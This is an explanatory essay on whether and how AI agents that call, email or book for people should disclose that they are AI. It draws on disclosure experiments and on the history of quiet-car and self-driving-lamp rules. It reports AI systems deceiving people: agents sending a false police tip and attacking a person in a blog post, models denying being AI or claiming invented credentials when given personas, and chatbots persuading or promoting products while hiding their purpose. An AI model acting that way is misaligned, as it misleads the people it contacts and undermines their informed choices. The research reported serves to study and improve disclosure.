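The US Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against secret blocking under existing law if a company sells subscriptions without telling customers that it degrades their agents. A general duty to disclose would probably need legislation. On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of a bill on agents' access to platforms.

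### From the server to the person

Even if all of this worked, the waiter in Lisbon would see nothing different on the screen. The restaurant's web server, or a security company working for it, would check the agent's signature and credential and let the request through, but the booking system has no field for the result. This illustrates why the European Commission does not accept a machine-readable mark alone.

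The website could pass the information on by saving the result of the check with the booking and sending it to any other software the restaurant uses, which might require a new field in each system. The result would then have to appear in words, such as "Booked by an AI agent for Ms Costa". A website with a contact form could add a similar line to the top of each message it forwards. If Claude had signed its request and the tip form in Philadelphia had worked this way, anyone who opened the tip would have known at once that it came from a machine.

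Article 50(1) binds the agent's provider, so it does not require a restaurant's website to do this. But some businesses would have reasons to do it anyway. A restaurant that could see which bookings came from agents might ask those customers to confirm by telephone, and so lose fewer tables to last-minute cancellations.

Staff would need to know that an unlabelled booking could still have come from an agent. If they assumed that every unlabelled booking came from a human, the system would make disguised agents more convincing. Until signing is common, a website could add a box to the form for AI agents to tick. A dishonest agent could leave it empty, but an honest one could tick it without keys or credentials, even from a browser on the user's own laptop.

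## 2019 to 2026: what experiments show about telling people

Suppose the restaurant's screen did show that an AI agent had made the booking, or the agent said so on the telephone. The waiter would then know this, and might trust the caller less or act differently, perhaps by asking for a deposit. A disclosure rule could be meant to change what people know, how much they trust the caller, or what they do, and achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others.

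### Unexpected calls

The largest effect comes from one of the earliest experiments. In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a tightly scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to Power Systems Design's *Artificial Intelligence can Improve Sales by Four Times*. When nobody told them that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient staff and about four times as much as inexperienced staff. Telling them before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent, which would leave the chatbot selling slightly less than the inexperienced staff.

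Customers hanging up explained only part of the drop. Those who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues saw this as a bias, since the chatbot was just as competent whether or not customers knew. But they measured sales, not whether customers benefited from what they bought. Customers may have good reason to be more cautious about buying a financial product from a machine that calls them unasked.

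Disclosing later in the call led to fewer lost sales, which gives companies a reason to delay, though EU law no longer allows them to. Disclosure also reduced sales less among customers with more experience of AI, so the effect may have shrunk since 2019.

A second field experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform whose voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced the probability that a driver responded by about 11 per cent. The two experiments measured different outcomes, and the people called had different incentives. A driver who ignores the dispatcher may lose work, whereas a customer loses nothing by refusing a sales call.

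Xu and colleagues also found that adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech increased the response probability by 5.6 per cent, the length of conversations by 24.9 per cent and drivers' intention to accept an order by 10.1 per cent. Results still improved when the chatbot also disclosed that it was a machine. Businesses can therefore comply with a disclosure rule and offset some of the losses from disclosure by making the machine sound more human, which would also make the disclosure easier for drivers to forget.

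Both experiments tested affected third parties, in that the customers and drivers dealt with the company but had not chosen to talk to its chatbot. Neither included people with no connection to the caller's business, such as a waiter who gets a call from a customer's AI agent. The technology was also old. Xu and colleagues' paper appeared in January 2026, but its reference number suggests they submitted it in 2022, before current voice models existed.

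### A game in which bots did better as humans

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate, but each can gain by exploiting the other. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people recruited online played at least 50 rounds of this game against either a person or a bot that learned from their moves. The researchers told about half the players the truth about their opponent and misled the others, so that they could separate the effect of what the opponent was from the effect of what players believed it was.

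Players cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent of rounds with people. But believing that the opponent was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, whether or not the belief was true. A bot that passed as human got more cooperation than a real person, but lost this advantage if players knew it was a bot. The belief made no significant difference in the first round, but reduced cooperation from the second round on, even when the opponent had just cooperated.

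The researchers told another 190 players that they were playing a bot, and that people did better if they treated it like a human. These players cooperated no more than those who got no advice. Players who cooperated more tended to earn more, so distrusting the bots probably cost players money.

The game is a simplified version of what an agent does when it negotiates or makes an appointment. The results suggest that people may become less cooperative when they learn an agent is a machine, even if it treats them fairly. But the players were volunteers in an experiment and could choose only between two moves, so the ten-point difference may not hold in real negotiations.

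### Whether an AI label makes arguments less persuasive

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a label makes people more sceptical of what an AI writes. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing it to an expert AI model, others saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

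The argument increased support for the policy by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label. It also had no significant effect on whether readers thought the message accurate or wanted to share it. Yet 94.6 per cent of those who saw the AI label thought an AI had written the text, compared with 31 per cent of those who saw no label. Older readers, however, responded less to the message when it carried the AI label than when it carried the human one.

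A machine that can converse has more opportunity to persuade, because it can answer objections. In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50(1) took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label modelled on it (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Each of the 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot built on GPT-5.6 that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide that it was trying to persuade them. One group saw no label, while another saw a card before the chat and a permanent banner during it, both stating that the content was AI-generated.

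Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The study was large enough to rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Afterwards, 97.8 per cent of people recalled the label, but they learned almost nothing new from it, because at least 98 per cent of each group, including those who saw no label, realised they had talked to a chatbot.

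A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. Seeing the instructions roughly halved the increase in support, to 6.3 points. Participants also rated the chatbot as more manipulative, argued against it more in their own minds and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

The researchers had presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy. Participants could therefore know that they were talking to a machine and whose side it was on, and still be persuaded as much as before. Naming an agent's principal, as the European Commission expects, may do little to protect people from persuasion unless they are also told what the agent is trying to achieve.

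The card revealed the chatbot's purpose, its method and its instruction to hide that purpose together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Few campaigns would volunteer that they had told a chatbot to hide its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### When the supposed source does matter

Two experiments on conspiracy theories had different results. In both, participants described a false or doubtful belief and then discussed it with a chatbot whose task was to change their mind.

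In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) described a chatbot to some of their 955 participants as an AI and to others as an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two groups. The word "expert" implied a human without saying so, and 21 per cent of those who saw it suspected it was an AI. Excluding them did not change the result.

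Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a more elaborate deception. Their 554 participants were sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines and held a conspiracy belief about the disease. Some thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the chatbot used delays and occasional spelling mistakes to seem human. These participants' confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points, compared with 7 points for those who knew it was an AI. Confidence barely changed in a control group that discussed the fire service.

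The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to be less defensive with a machine, but participants thought the supposed human was more neutral. However, the experiment excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained in the human-label group may have been more trusting. The chatbot also wrote in a less polite, more human style in both groups, which may have put off people who expected a typical AI.

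The source may have mattered more to these participants because health is a sensitive subject. The experiment also compared the truth with an outright lie, whereas most disclosure rules replace silence with the truth. Still, the result shows that a label can sometimes reduce persuasion, and that it may do so even when the machine is right. Ballot and colleagues point out that this gives people who want to manipulate others another reason to hide their use of AI.

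### Knowing, trusting and acting

The best-supported finding is that disclosure helps people know what they are dealing with when they don't already know. The label in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment tripled the share of readers who recognised AI text. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, almost everyone already knew without the label. Affected third parties are more like the readers in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, because an unexpected email or call seldom comes with the cues of a chatbot's website.

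Disclosure is less reliable at reducing people's trust in a machine. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on trust or anything else. Banners warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong reduced trust and made participants less likely to want to use it again.

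Those warnings did not significantly change whether participants thought they had been in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends. The researchers concluded that labels change what people think of an AI without reducing its influence. But the effects on trust and influence differed less than that suggests, and both were small at most. The stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and participants' belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the drop in trust was statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a drop of up to about 0.2 in participants' belief that they were right.

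In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored. When the chatbot promoted these without saying so, 61.2 per cent of people chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent using ordinary search. When people were warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books were labelled "Sponsored", the share was 55.5 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a drop of up to about 12 points.

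This test examined the disclosure of advertising rather than AI, and everyone using the chatbot had agreed to take part in a shopping task. It still casts doubt on the idea that revealing a machine's purpose will always protect people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants saw exactly what the chatbot would argue and how, while the book buyers learned only that theirs favoured certain titles. The buyers may also have thought that a sponsored book was as good as any other.

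In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as less persuasive after learning that it had been adapting to their bodily signals, but the effect on their attitudes was less clear. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings.

Disclosure changed behaviour most in the sales calls and the cooperation game. People who got a sales call could refuse to buy or hang up. In the persuasion experiments, people had agreed to listen and usually had to finish at least part of a conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their design could not show whether a label would stop people from engaging. Disclosure may therefore affect whether people deal with a machine more than how they weigh its arguments. No experiment has yet tested this directly by sending people an unexpected message from a persuasive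 AI and letting them ignore it.

### Asking a machine whether it is one

People who suspect they are talking to a machine can also ask whether they are. Gausen and colleagues tested six text models with 20 wordings of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 sets of instructions, repeating each combination ten times. They counted only a clear statement that the model was AI as disclosure, and treated both evasive answers and claims to be human as failures.

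A later benchmark from the same institute, *RealityTest* (2026), used questions from 784 people in 49 countries. They read or heard part of a conversation, then wrote or recorded what they would say next to find out whether their partner was human. Only 31 per cent of responses were direct questions. Others were questions about personal experiences or requests for something a machine might be unable to do, such as a video call, and 37 per cent did not clearly test whether the partner was human. People asked directly least often when they suspected deception, and in dating conversations they may have worried about offending a real person.

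The benchmark then used the direct questions to test 17 text models and 6 speech models in roles such as a bank's customer-service agent, with instructions that did not mention disclosure. Text models disclosed that they were AI in 8 to 92 per cent of cases, and speech models in 10 to 57 per cent. GPT-4o did so in 13 per cent and the newer GPT-5.1 in 86 per cent. All the Google models were among the lowest. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. Developers have released newer models since, so the ranking may have changed.

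Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, had the highest rate, but someone who receives a tip through a form has no opportunity to ask.

The table shows how often models disclosed that they were AI under different deployer instructions. It covers text models in the first test and the six best text and speech models in the second.

| Instructions to the model | Gausen and colleagues | *RealityTest* |
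|---|---|---|
| No role, or an ordinary assistant | Nearly 100% for most models | 75–91% |
| Play a role | Under 50% for most models | 52–78% |
| Play a role and stay in character | Lower still | Lower still |
| Never admit to being AI | Under 1.5% for every model | 3–27% |

Role-playing reduced disclosure more in the first test, perhaps because the roles differed. Gausen and colleagues used human characters, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, while many of the roles in the second test were jobs that a machine could do.

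A model may also imply that it is human without anyone asking. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 models with downloadable weights in the role of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or small-business owner, using questions such as how they had acquired their knowledge. The models revealed that they were AI in at least 99.8 per cent of answers when they had no professional role, but in only 36.2 per cent when they had one. In these roles, some described medical training they had never had. The questions did not ask whether the model was an AI, so staying in character was not always a denial.

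Diep then changed the neurosurgeon's instructions. Telling the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised disclosure from 22.7 to 66.6 per cent, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2 per cent. A business that wants its agent to be open can therefore increase disclosure with one specific sentence. Such an instruction doesn't work well if a business wants its agent to deny being AI. When Gausen and colleagues combined an instruction to disclose with one to deny, disclosure stayed below 25 per cent.

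### Notices on the screen and honesty in the model

A company can put the notice in the interface, meaning the software around the model, for example as a banner or a recorded sentence before a call. The model can't omit this notice, even if a user prompts it to, and people don't have to ask whether they are dealing with a machine. But a business can leave the notice out, and it may not appear when the agent moves from a website to the telephone.

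Developers could build honesty about being an AI into the model itself, so that it carries over from one product to another. During training, they could reward truthful answers about whether the model is an AI, or teach it to ignore instructions to deny it. They could also add a filter that detects the question and blocks false answers. Gausen and colleagues recommend such methods because disclosure would no longer depend on every business that uses the model. They haven't yet shown that these methods make disclosure reliable, and honest answers wouldn't help people who never think to ask.

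For an agent that contacts strangers, the interface notice is more useful because it reaches everyone at the start. An honest model is a second safeguard if the notice is missing or the person misses it.

### Reminders for people attached to a chatbot

In February 2026, public health and media researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in an opinion paper that regularly reminding users that a chatbot is not human, as New York and California require, might not work and could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Laestadius as doubting that the reminders would greatly reduce the risks for people who seek out a chatbot knowing it is not human.

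The researchers worry most that reminding lonely or isolated people that a chatbot isn't human might deepen their distress when they turn to it for support. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. One case cannot show what effect reminders have. The researchers think reminders may be less harmful in less emotional conversations.

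This argument is a reason to test reminders, but it is not experimental evidence against them. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word the reminders. In the closest measurement, by Ibrahim and colleagues, banners did not change how understood, validated or cared for participants felt. But the participants had only just started talking to the chatbot, so their reactions are a poor guide to those of someone who has talked to one every day for months.

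The concern hardly applies to affected third parties. A receptionist who has just answered a call has no attachment for a disclosure to disrupt.

### Whether people stop noticing

The European Commission's warning against labelling too often rests on habituation, and Gausen and colleagues cite earlier research that identifies it as a weakness of interface notices. But none of these experiments measured habituation to AI disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list it as an open question because each participant had only one conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues kept their banner on screen throughout, but for only eight exchanges.

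Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that 29.5 per cent of participants who were shown no label remembered seeing one. AI labels may already be so familiar that people assume they are there. If so, asking people whether they saw a label would be a poor test of whether they still pay attention to labels.

People might also keep noticing a disclosure but stop reacting to it. This did not happen within the cooperation game's 50 rounds, where the bot's opponents who believed they were playing a machine cooperated less throughout. But in the sales calls, customers with more experience of AI reacted less, which suggests that reactions may fade. Becoming less wary would be reasonable if the machines had proved reliable, but people who stopped noticing the disclosure would be as uninformed as before.

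Researchers could tell the two apart by following people who regularly get calls from agents, such as receptionists. After several weeks, the researchers could leave the disclosure out of some calls and ask the receptionists right afterwards whether the caller was a person or a machine. Receptionists who still listened for the disclosure would notice that it was missing.

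## Judging disclosure rules for AI agents by the record of quiet cars

The EU's disclosure duty has applied for only four months, so there is little direct evidence of what it achieves. The rules for quiet cars have a much longer record, but that record is useful only where the two problems are alike.

### Where the cases match

In both cases, people relied on an accidental cue that engineers removed while improving the product. No rule protected the cue because nobody had needed one before. The burden also falls on people who neither made nor bought the product, such as pedestrians or the staff who take a booking from Ms Costa's agent.

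Blind people, the group most exposed to quiet cars, noticed the problem first and complained six years before anyone published crash figures. The same has been only partly true of agents. Volunteers who run forums and free software projects were among the first to object to them. But someone deceived by an agent usually doesn't know it, unlike a blind pedestrian who finds that a Prius has gone past unheard. The Reddit forum's members and the Philadelphia police found out only when someone told them. A lack of complaints about agents is therefore poor evidence that they cause no trouble.

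Lawmakers regulated both quiet cars and AI agents on good evidence that people failed to notice them but weak evidence that this was hurting anyone. Later research did not fully settle whether quiet cars were hurting people. Harm statistics are even less likely to show whether a disclosure rule for AI agents works, because nobody counts how many people agents contact.

### Where they differ

It makes more sense to judge a disclosure rule by whether people know what contacted them than by what they do next. A car's sound calls for much the same response from everyone, which is to stay out of the way, so a regulator can say that a pedestrian should have waited. A disclosure leaves people to decide how to respond, and a regulator can't say that a receptionist should have trusted a caller less. Customers who knew that a sales caller was a chatbot bought far less, while readers of an argument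 labelled as AI-generated were as persuaded as other readers, and neither group was necessarily wrong.

Relatively few companies make cars, and an authority can test one example of each model. But anyone can change an agent's behavior by editing its instructions, or run a downloaded model at home. Gausen and colleagues point out that there may be no central platform for a regulator to audit. Software is easier to correct than cars, though, because a provider can update every copy of a hosted agent at once.

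Rules for quiet cars and AI agents differ most in what people gain by evading them. Owners who disable a car's sound do so only because they dislike it, but the sales chatbot sold about five times as much when customers didn't know it was a machine. Carmakers' willingness to comply is therefore weak evidence of how companies will behave when concealment is profitable.

### Lamps for cars that drive themselves

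An automated car falls between the two cases. Pedestrians can see the car but may not be able to tell whether a person is driving it. McLoughlin, writing for the mapping company HERE, recalls a viral video in which San Francisco police stopped a car and found nobody at the wheel. McLoughlin expects such surprises to become more likely as sensors shrink and automated cars come to look like other cars.

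A self-driving car can be more misleading with someone in the driving seat than with the seat empty. At level 3 on the scale used by SAE International, an engineering standards body, the car drives itself in limited conditions while a person stays ready to take over. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 480* (2025), an analysis of a bill on such cars, explains that pedestrians and other drivers may look for eye contact from a person who isn't driving. An agent that writes from Ms Costa's own email account similarly gives the false impression that she is doing the writing.

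In 2019 SAE recommended marker lamps that light up when the automated system is driving, in turquoise so that they would stand out from a car's other lights. Mercedes-Benz (2023) announced that it had permission to test the lamps on California's freeways and to fit them to production cars in Nevada from the 2026 model year. The California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024) says the agency granted its permit specifically to study how other road users interacted with the lamps. But the Mercedes system worked only on highways, in daylight and below 40 mph (64 km/h). A freeway trial could not reveal much about pedestrians, the people most likely to look for eye contact.

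California then changed its law to permit the lamps, but not require them. The law had allowed only white or yellow lights at the front of a car and red at the back, with some exceptions. The bill passed the state Senate by 39 votes to none and, according to LegiScan's *CA SB480* (2025), became law on 6 October 2025.

NHTSA proposed a similar national rule in October 2026. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* describes steady cyan (blue-green) lamps that would come on only when the system was driving and nobody had to watch the road. Carmakers could choose whether to fit them, and a car with the lamps could have four to eight. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that NHTSA had not quantified any safety benefit and thought it had too little information to require the lamps.

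China shows what can happen when manufacturers choose a signal before regulators do. Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto began fitting turquoise self-driving lamps in 2022 and that most of China's brands followed. The industry ministry has now reportedly told manufacturers to stop, because a standard in force since 2020 permits only white, yellow, amber and red exterior lights. Road users had also complained that some lamps were too bright or sat at eye level. Hundreds of thousands of cars have the lamps, and the ministry has yet to decide whether owners may keep using them.

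Jack Stilgoe, a researcher at University College London, led the best-known study of whether people want such labels. Space Daily's *UK public want self-driving cars to be labelled* (2022) reports that the team surveyed 4,860 members of the British public in late 2021, and that 86 per cent wanted self-driving vehicles to carry a label. Jerry, a US car-insurance service, reports that only 44 per cent of experts agreed, although it credits the survey to the wrong university and gives a slightly different figure for the public. The survey did not test whether a label would make people safer.

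Opponents of labels worry that people will bully automated cars. An automated car has to stop for anyone who steps in front of it, so people who recognise one might cut in or block it for fun. The California committee says others had raised this concern with SAE, but gives no examples. Labels could also make people overcautious, so they brake sharply or leave large gaps around a car that is driving normally.

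Agents could face similar reactions. Players in the cooperation game exploited a partner more often when they thought it was a bot, and some customers hung up on a chatbot that disclosed what it was. But hiding that a car is automated is a poor way to prevent bullying, because people can already recognise a robotaxi by its empty driving seat. Penalising people who obstruct the car would be more direct. Some extra caution is reasonable while people don't know what the machine can do, and they can learn that from experience only if they know which cars are automated.

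The lamps have met less opposition than disclosure by sales chatbots is likely to meet. The main US carmakers' association supported California's bill, and no organisation registered opposition. SAE had suggested that lamps might make people more comfortable with automated cars, so manufacturers could expect to benefit from having their cars recognised as automated. Voluntary signals may work where companies benefit in this way, but are unlikely to work for a company that sells more when customers mistake its software for a person.

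A signal that shows who is driving a car also doesn't replace one that makes the car noticeable. Sun (2024), in *Evaluating the Need for Additional Noise in Autonomous Electric Vehicles*, put 40 cyclists in virtual reality with automated electric cars that had a visual display. The cyclists noticed the cars earlier and slowed more smoothly when the cars also made a sound. A blind pedestrian can't see a lamp that signals that a car is driving itself. An AI agent's disclosure has the same weakness if only some recipients can perceive it, for example when an email's AI label is an image that a screen reader can't read aloud.

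### What a rule for agents should require

US law lists what a car's sound must convey, including the car's location and operation. A rule for AI agents also needs a list of what they must disclose. The European Commission's guidelines provide two items for it: that the agent is an AI system and whom it is acting for.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, gives another reason to name the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies that law to AI and argues for new infrastructure to make agents visible. A human agent who signs a contract without saying whom it is for usually becomes a party to it, so the other side has someone to sue. An AI agent can't be a party to a contract, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. If Ms Costa's agent books a private room and conceals her name, the restaurant has nobody to hold to the booking.

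People may also need to reach someone who can intervene, as Scott Shambaugh needed to when an agent attacked him in a blog post. California already requires automated cars to carry a two-way device that lets emergency officials speak to a remote human operator. An agent could similarly give a telephone number or address that a person monitors.

Disclosure rules should require an agent to state its purpose when it is trying to persuade someone. People who saw a chatbot's full instructions were much less persuaded by it, though a short statement of purpose might have a smaller effect. An agent booking a restaurant table needn't state its purpose, because the request makes it clear.

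**When a signal is unnecessary.** Under the UN rule, testers can measure whether a car is loud enough without an added sound, but the EU's exception for obvious AI systems relies on each provider's judgement. A regulator could make the exception measurable by allowing it only if, say, 95 per cent of each group likely to meet the system recognised it as AI without being told. In the labelling experiments, the chatbot that almost everyone recognised would have qualified, but the AI text that fewer than a third of readers recognised would not. Providers would need to repeat the measurement as systems improve, because a voice that sounds artificial now may sound human in a year.

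A signal can also mislead if it stays on too long. NHTSA's proposed lamps would have to go off as soon as someone in the car was expected to watch the road again. Likewise, an employee who takes over a call from an AI agent should tell the caller that a person is now on the line.

An AI agent's provider should prevent both the agent's principal and any business deploying it from turning off its disclosure. Regulators at first allowed or even required quiet cars to have a switch that paused the alert sound, then banned the switch because drivers could not be trusted to know who was nearby. An agent's principal is in a worse position to decide, since the principal may benefit from concealment. The provider should also check the disclosure after every update. After selling its cars, Tesla added a feature that could drown out their alert sound.

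People who want an AI character to stay in role pose a different problem, because they already know it is an AI. Gausen and colleagues separate identity from role. An AI companion asked "Are you my girlfriend?" may say yes, since that is a role it can play, but it must say no if asked whether it is human. Users could reasonably switch off their own reminders that the companion is an AI, but that choice should not affect anyone else it contacts.

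Different models of car can sound different, and many people still don't recognise the sounds as cars. Agents can avoid this problem because they can use words. A rule could standardise the first few words of an agent's message in each language, such as "This is an AI system calling for", and leave the voice and the rest of the message to the provider.

Gausen and colleagues considered standardising the question instead, so that a fixed phrase such as "AI alert" would make any model disclose that it is an AI. They decided against it because people would have to know the phrase, small variations might fail, and attackers would know what to suppress. A fixed opening avoids the first two problems because the listener doesn't have to say anything, but a dishonest user could still easily remove it.

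To limit nuisance, the UN rule sets a maximum loudness for cars, and NHTSA's proposal would stop manufacturers from adding strips of cyan lights along the body. A rule for agents could limit disclosure to one short sentence at the start of a conversation, repeated only if someone asks or before the agent makes a commitment. "I'm an AI system calling on behalf of Ms Costa" takes about four seconds to say, so a receptionist who took 60 such calls a day would spend four minutes listening to disclosures. The calls themselves would probably be a greater burden, and a disclosure rule wouldn't limit their number.

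### A test of whether people have noticed

The nearest thing to a performance test for disclosure is the set of direct questions that Gausen and colleagues put to AI models. They released the code and checked their automated grading against human judgements. A regulator could use the method now, but it covers only single questions in English and tests disclosure only when someone asks.

An authority could design a test closer to the law's purpose by questioning the people an agent contacts. It could recruit 300 people from the general public and 100 from each group likely to find disclosure hardest to notice, such as older people, people with impaired hearing and people using a second language. Over a month, participants would receive calls and messages at home or work, half from the agent and half from human testers. They would know they were in a study, but not which calls and messages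 were part of it. Soon after each one, they would fill in a short questionnaire about who or what had contacted them, and on whose behalf.

The authority would count only the last week's answers, when people had had time to stop paying attention. It might set these limits:

| Result | General public | Each harder-to-reach group |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that an AI agent contacted them | At least 90% | At least 80% |
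| Could say whom the agent was acting for | At least 80% | At least 70% |
| Mistook a human tester for an AI agent | At most 10% | At most 15% |

The human testers are essential because if people assumed that every unexpected call came from a machine, an agent would score 100 per cent without disclosing anything. In mixed teams, people labelled only 32 per cent of the undisclosed AI members and 28 per cent of the humans as AI, so the AI members would have failed on the first and last rows.

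The 90 per cent limit looks achievable for written text, because 94.6 per cent of readers who saw an AI label knew that an AI had written the text. But those readers were in an experiment, and a busy receptionist might do worse. None of the disclosure experiments measured whether people remember an agent's principal, so the limits in the second row are guesses that a trial would have to correct.

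Because of sampling error, about 88 people in a group of 100 would need to recognise the agent to show convincingly that it met the 80 per cent limit. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that result would run from about 80 to 93 per cent.

Repeating human tests for every agent would be slow and expensive. Car regulators avoided a similar expense by using research on hearing to set decibel limits, which a microphone can check. An authority could likewise use human tests to approve standard disclosures for calls, emails and forms, then check by computer that each agent delivers them. If an agent gave the disclosure in all 300 simulated contacts, the authority could be 95 per cent confident that it would omit it less than 1 per cent of the time in similar conditions. Some simulations should instruct the agent to pose as human, because models usually obey such instructions.

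The authority would still need to repeat the human tests every few years, because a car can pass its official test and be hard to locate. A disclosure that works for a single call may fail when a receptionist takes dozens of calls a day, or when booking software removes it from a message before anyone reads it.

### Objections to a disclosure duty

The people most likely to cause harm are the least likely to comply with a disclosure rule. A fraudster can run a downloaded model and tell it to say that it is human. Honest disclosure by others may even make the fraudster more convincing. Suppose a receptionist gets 50 calls from people and 50 from agents, and 45 of the agents disclose what they are. Only 5 of the other 55 callers are agents, so the receptionist has good reason to relax, even though those 5 are the agents whose operators chose to hide them.

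This is a sound objection to relying on disclosure to prevent fraud, which requires other tools, such as checks on payments and callers' numbers. It is a weaker reason to abandon the duty. Most of the agents a receptionist deals with will probably come from ordinary businesses, and with the duty in place the receptionist will know that those are AI agents. A failure to disclose is also easier for authorities to prove than fraud. Gausen and colleagues add that if models were trained to answer honestly, a deceiver would have to work to suppress the honest answer or risk exposure when someone asked.

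In the United States, a disclosure duty must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), by the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, argues that bots are a new medium that can inform, entertain and criticise, and that a law covering all of them could restrict legitimate speech. Enforcement could also threaten anonymity, because an authority may have to find out who runs an account to establish whether it is a bot, and the account may belong to a person with good reason to stay anonymous.

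A narrower duty would be easier to defend. In a 1988 case brought by the National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina and others, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their past collections had gone to charity. But the Court added that the state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. A duty to say that a caller is an AI system resembles that simpler disclosure. A duty to say whom an agent acts for is riskier in politics, where the Court has protected anonymous leaflets. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by covering agents that contact individuals or make commitments, and exempting accounts that publish satire or art to the general public.

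Naming the principal can also invade the principal's privacy. Proof of authorisation without a name, as Pattison and colleagues suggest, would be enough for simple enquiries. Where something might go wrong later, an agent could give a reference number that works like a number plate. A plate lets the police trace a car after a collision without showing passers-by the driver's name. The agent's provider would link the reference number to a principal only after a valid legal request. The provider would then hold a record of what people used their agents for, so the law would have to limit how long providers could keep it.

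The remaining objection is that if businesses hang up on agents or block them, a disclosure duty will make life harder for people who rely on agents because they find the alternatives difficult. Someone who can't speak clearly may use an agent to make telephone calls, and a blind person may use one on a website that doesn't work with a screen reader. Pattison and colleagues compare an agent to the relative who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't, and argue that blocking the delegate also blocks the person. They expect agents to give ordinary people the kind of help that wealthy people already get from lawyers and personal assistants, so refusing agents would also widen the gap between the two groups.

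Agents used by people with disabilities should still have to disclose what they are, because receptionists and other recipients may have disabilities too and need to know what they are dealing with. Disability law suggests a way to protect the agents' users. Deaf Americans can telephone businesses through a relay service, in which an operator reads out what the caller types. Some businesses used to hang up, often because they took the operator for a telemarketer. Federal rules now require businesses open to the public to respond to relay calls as they would to other calls. Lawmakers could pair the duty to disclose with a similar duty to serve people who use an agent because of a disability, unless the agent poses a specific risk such as fraud. To protect those people's privacy, businesses should not be allowed to demand proof of disability before taking a booking.

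The law also needs to distinguish an AI agent from a synthetic voice. A person who types words for a speech synthesiser to read aloud is speaking for themselves, and should not have to announce that they are an AI.
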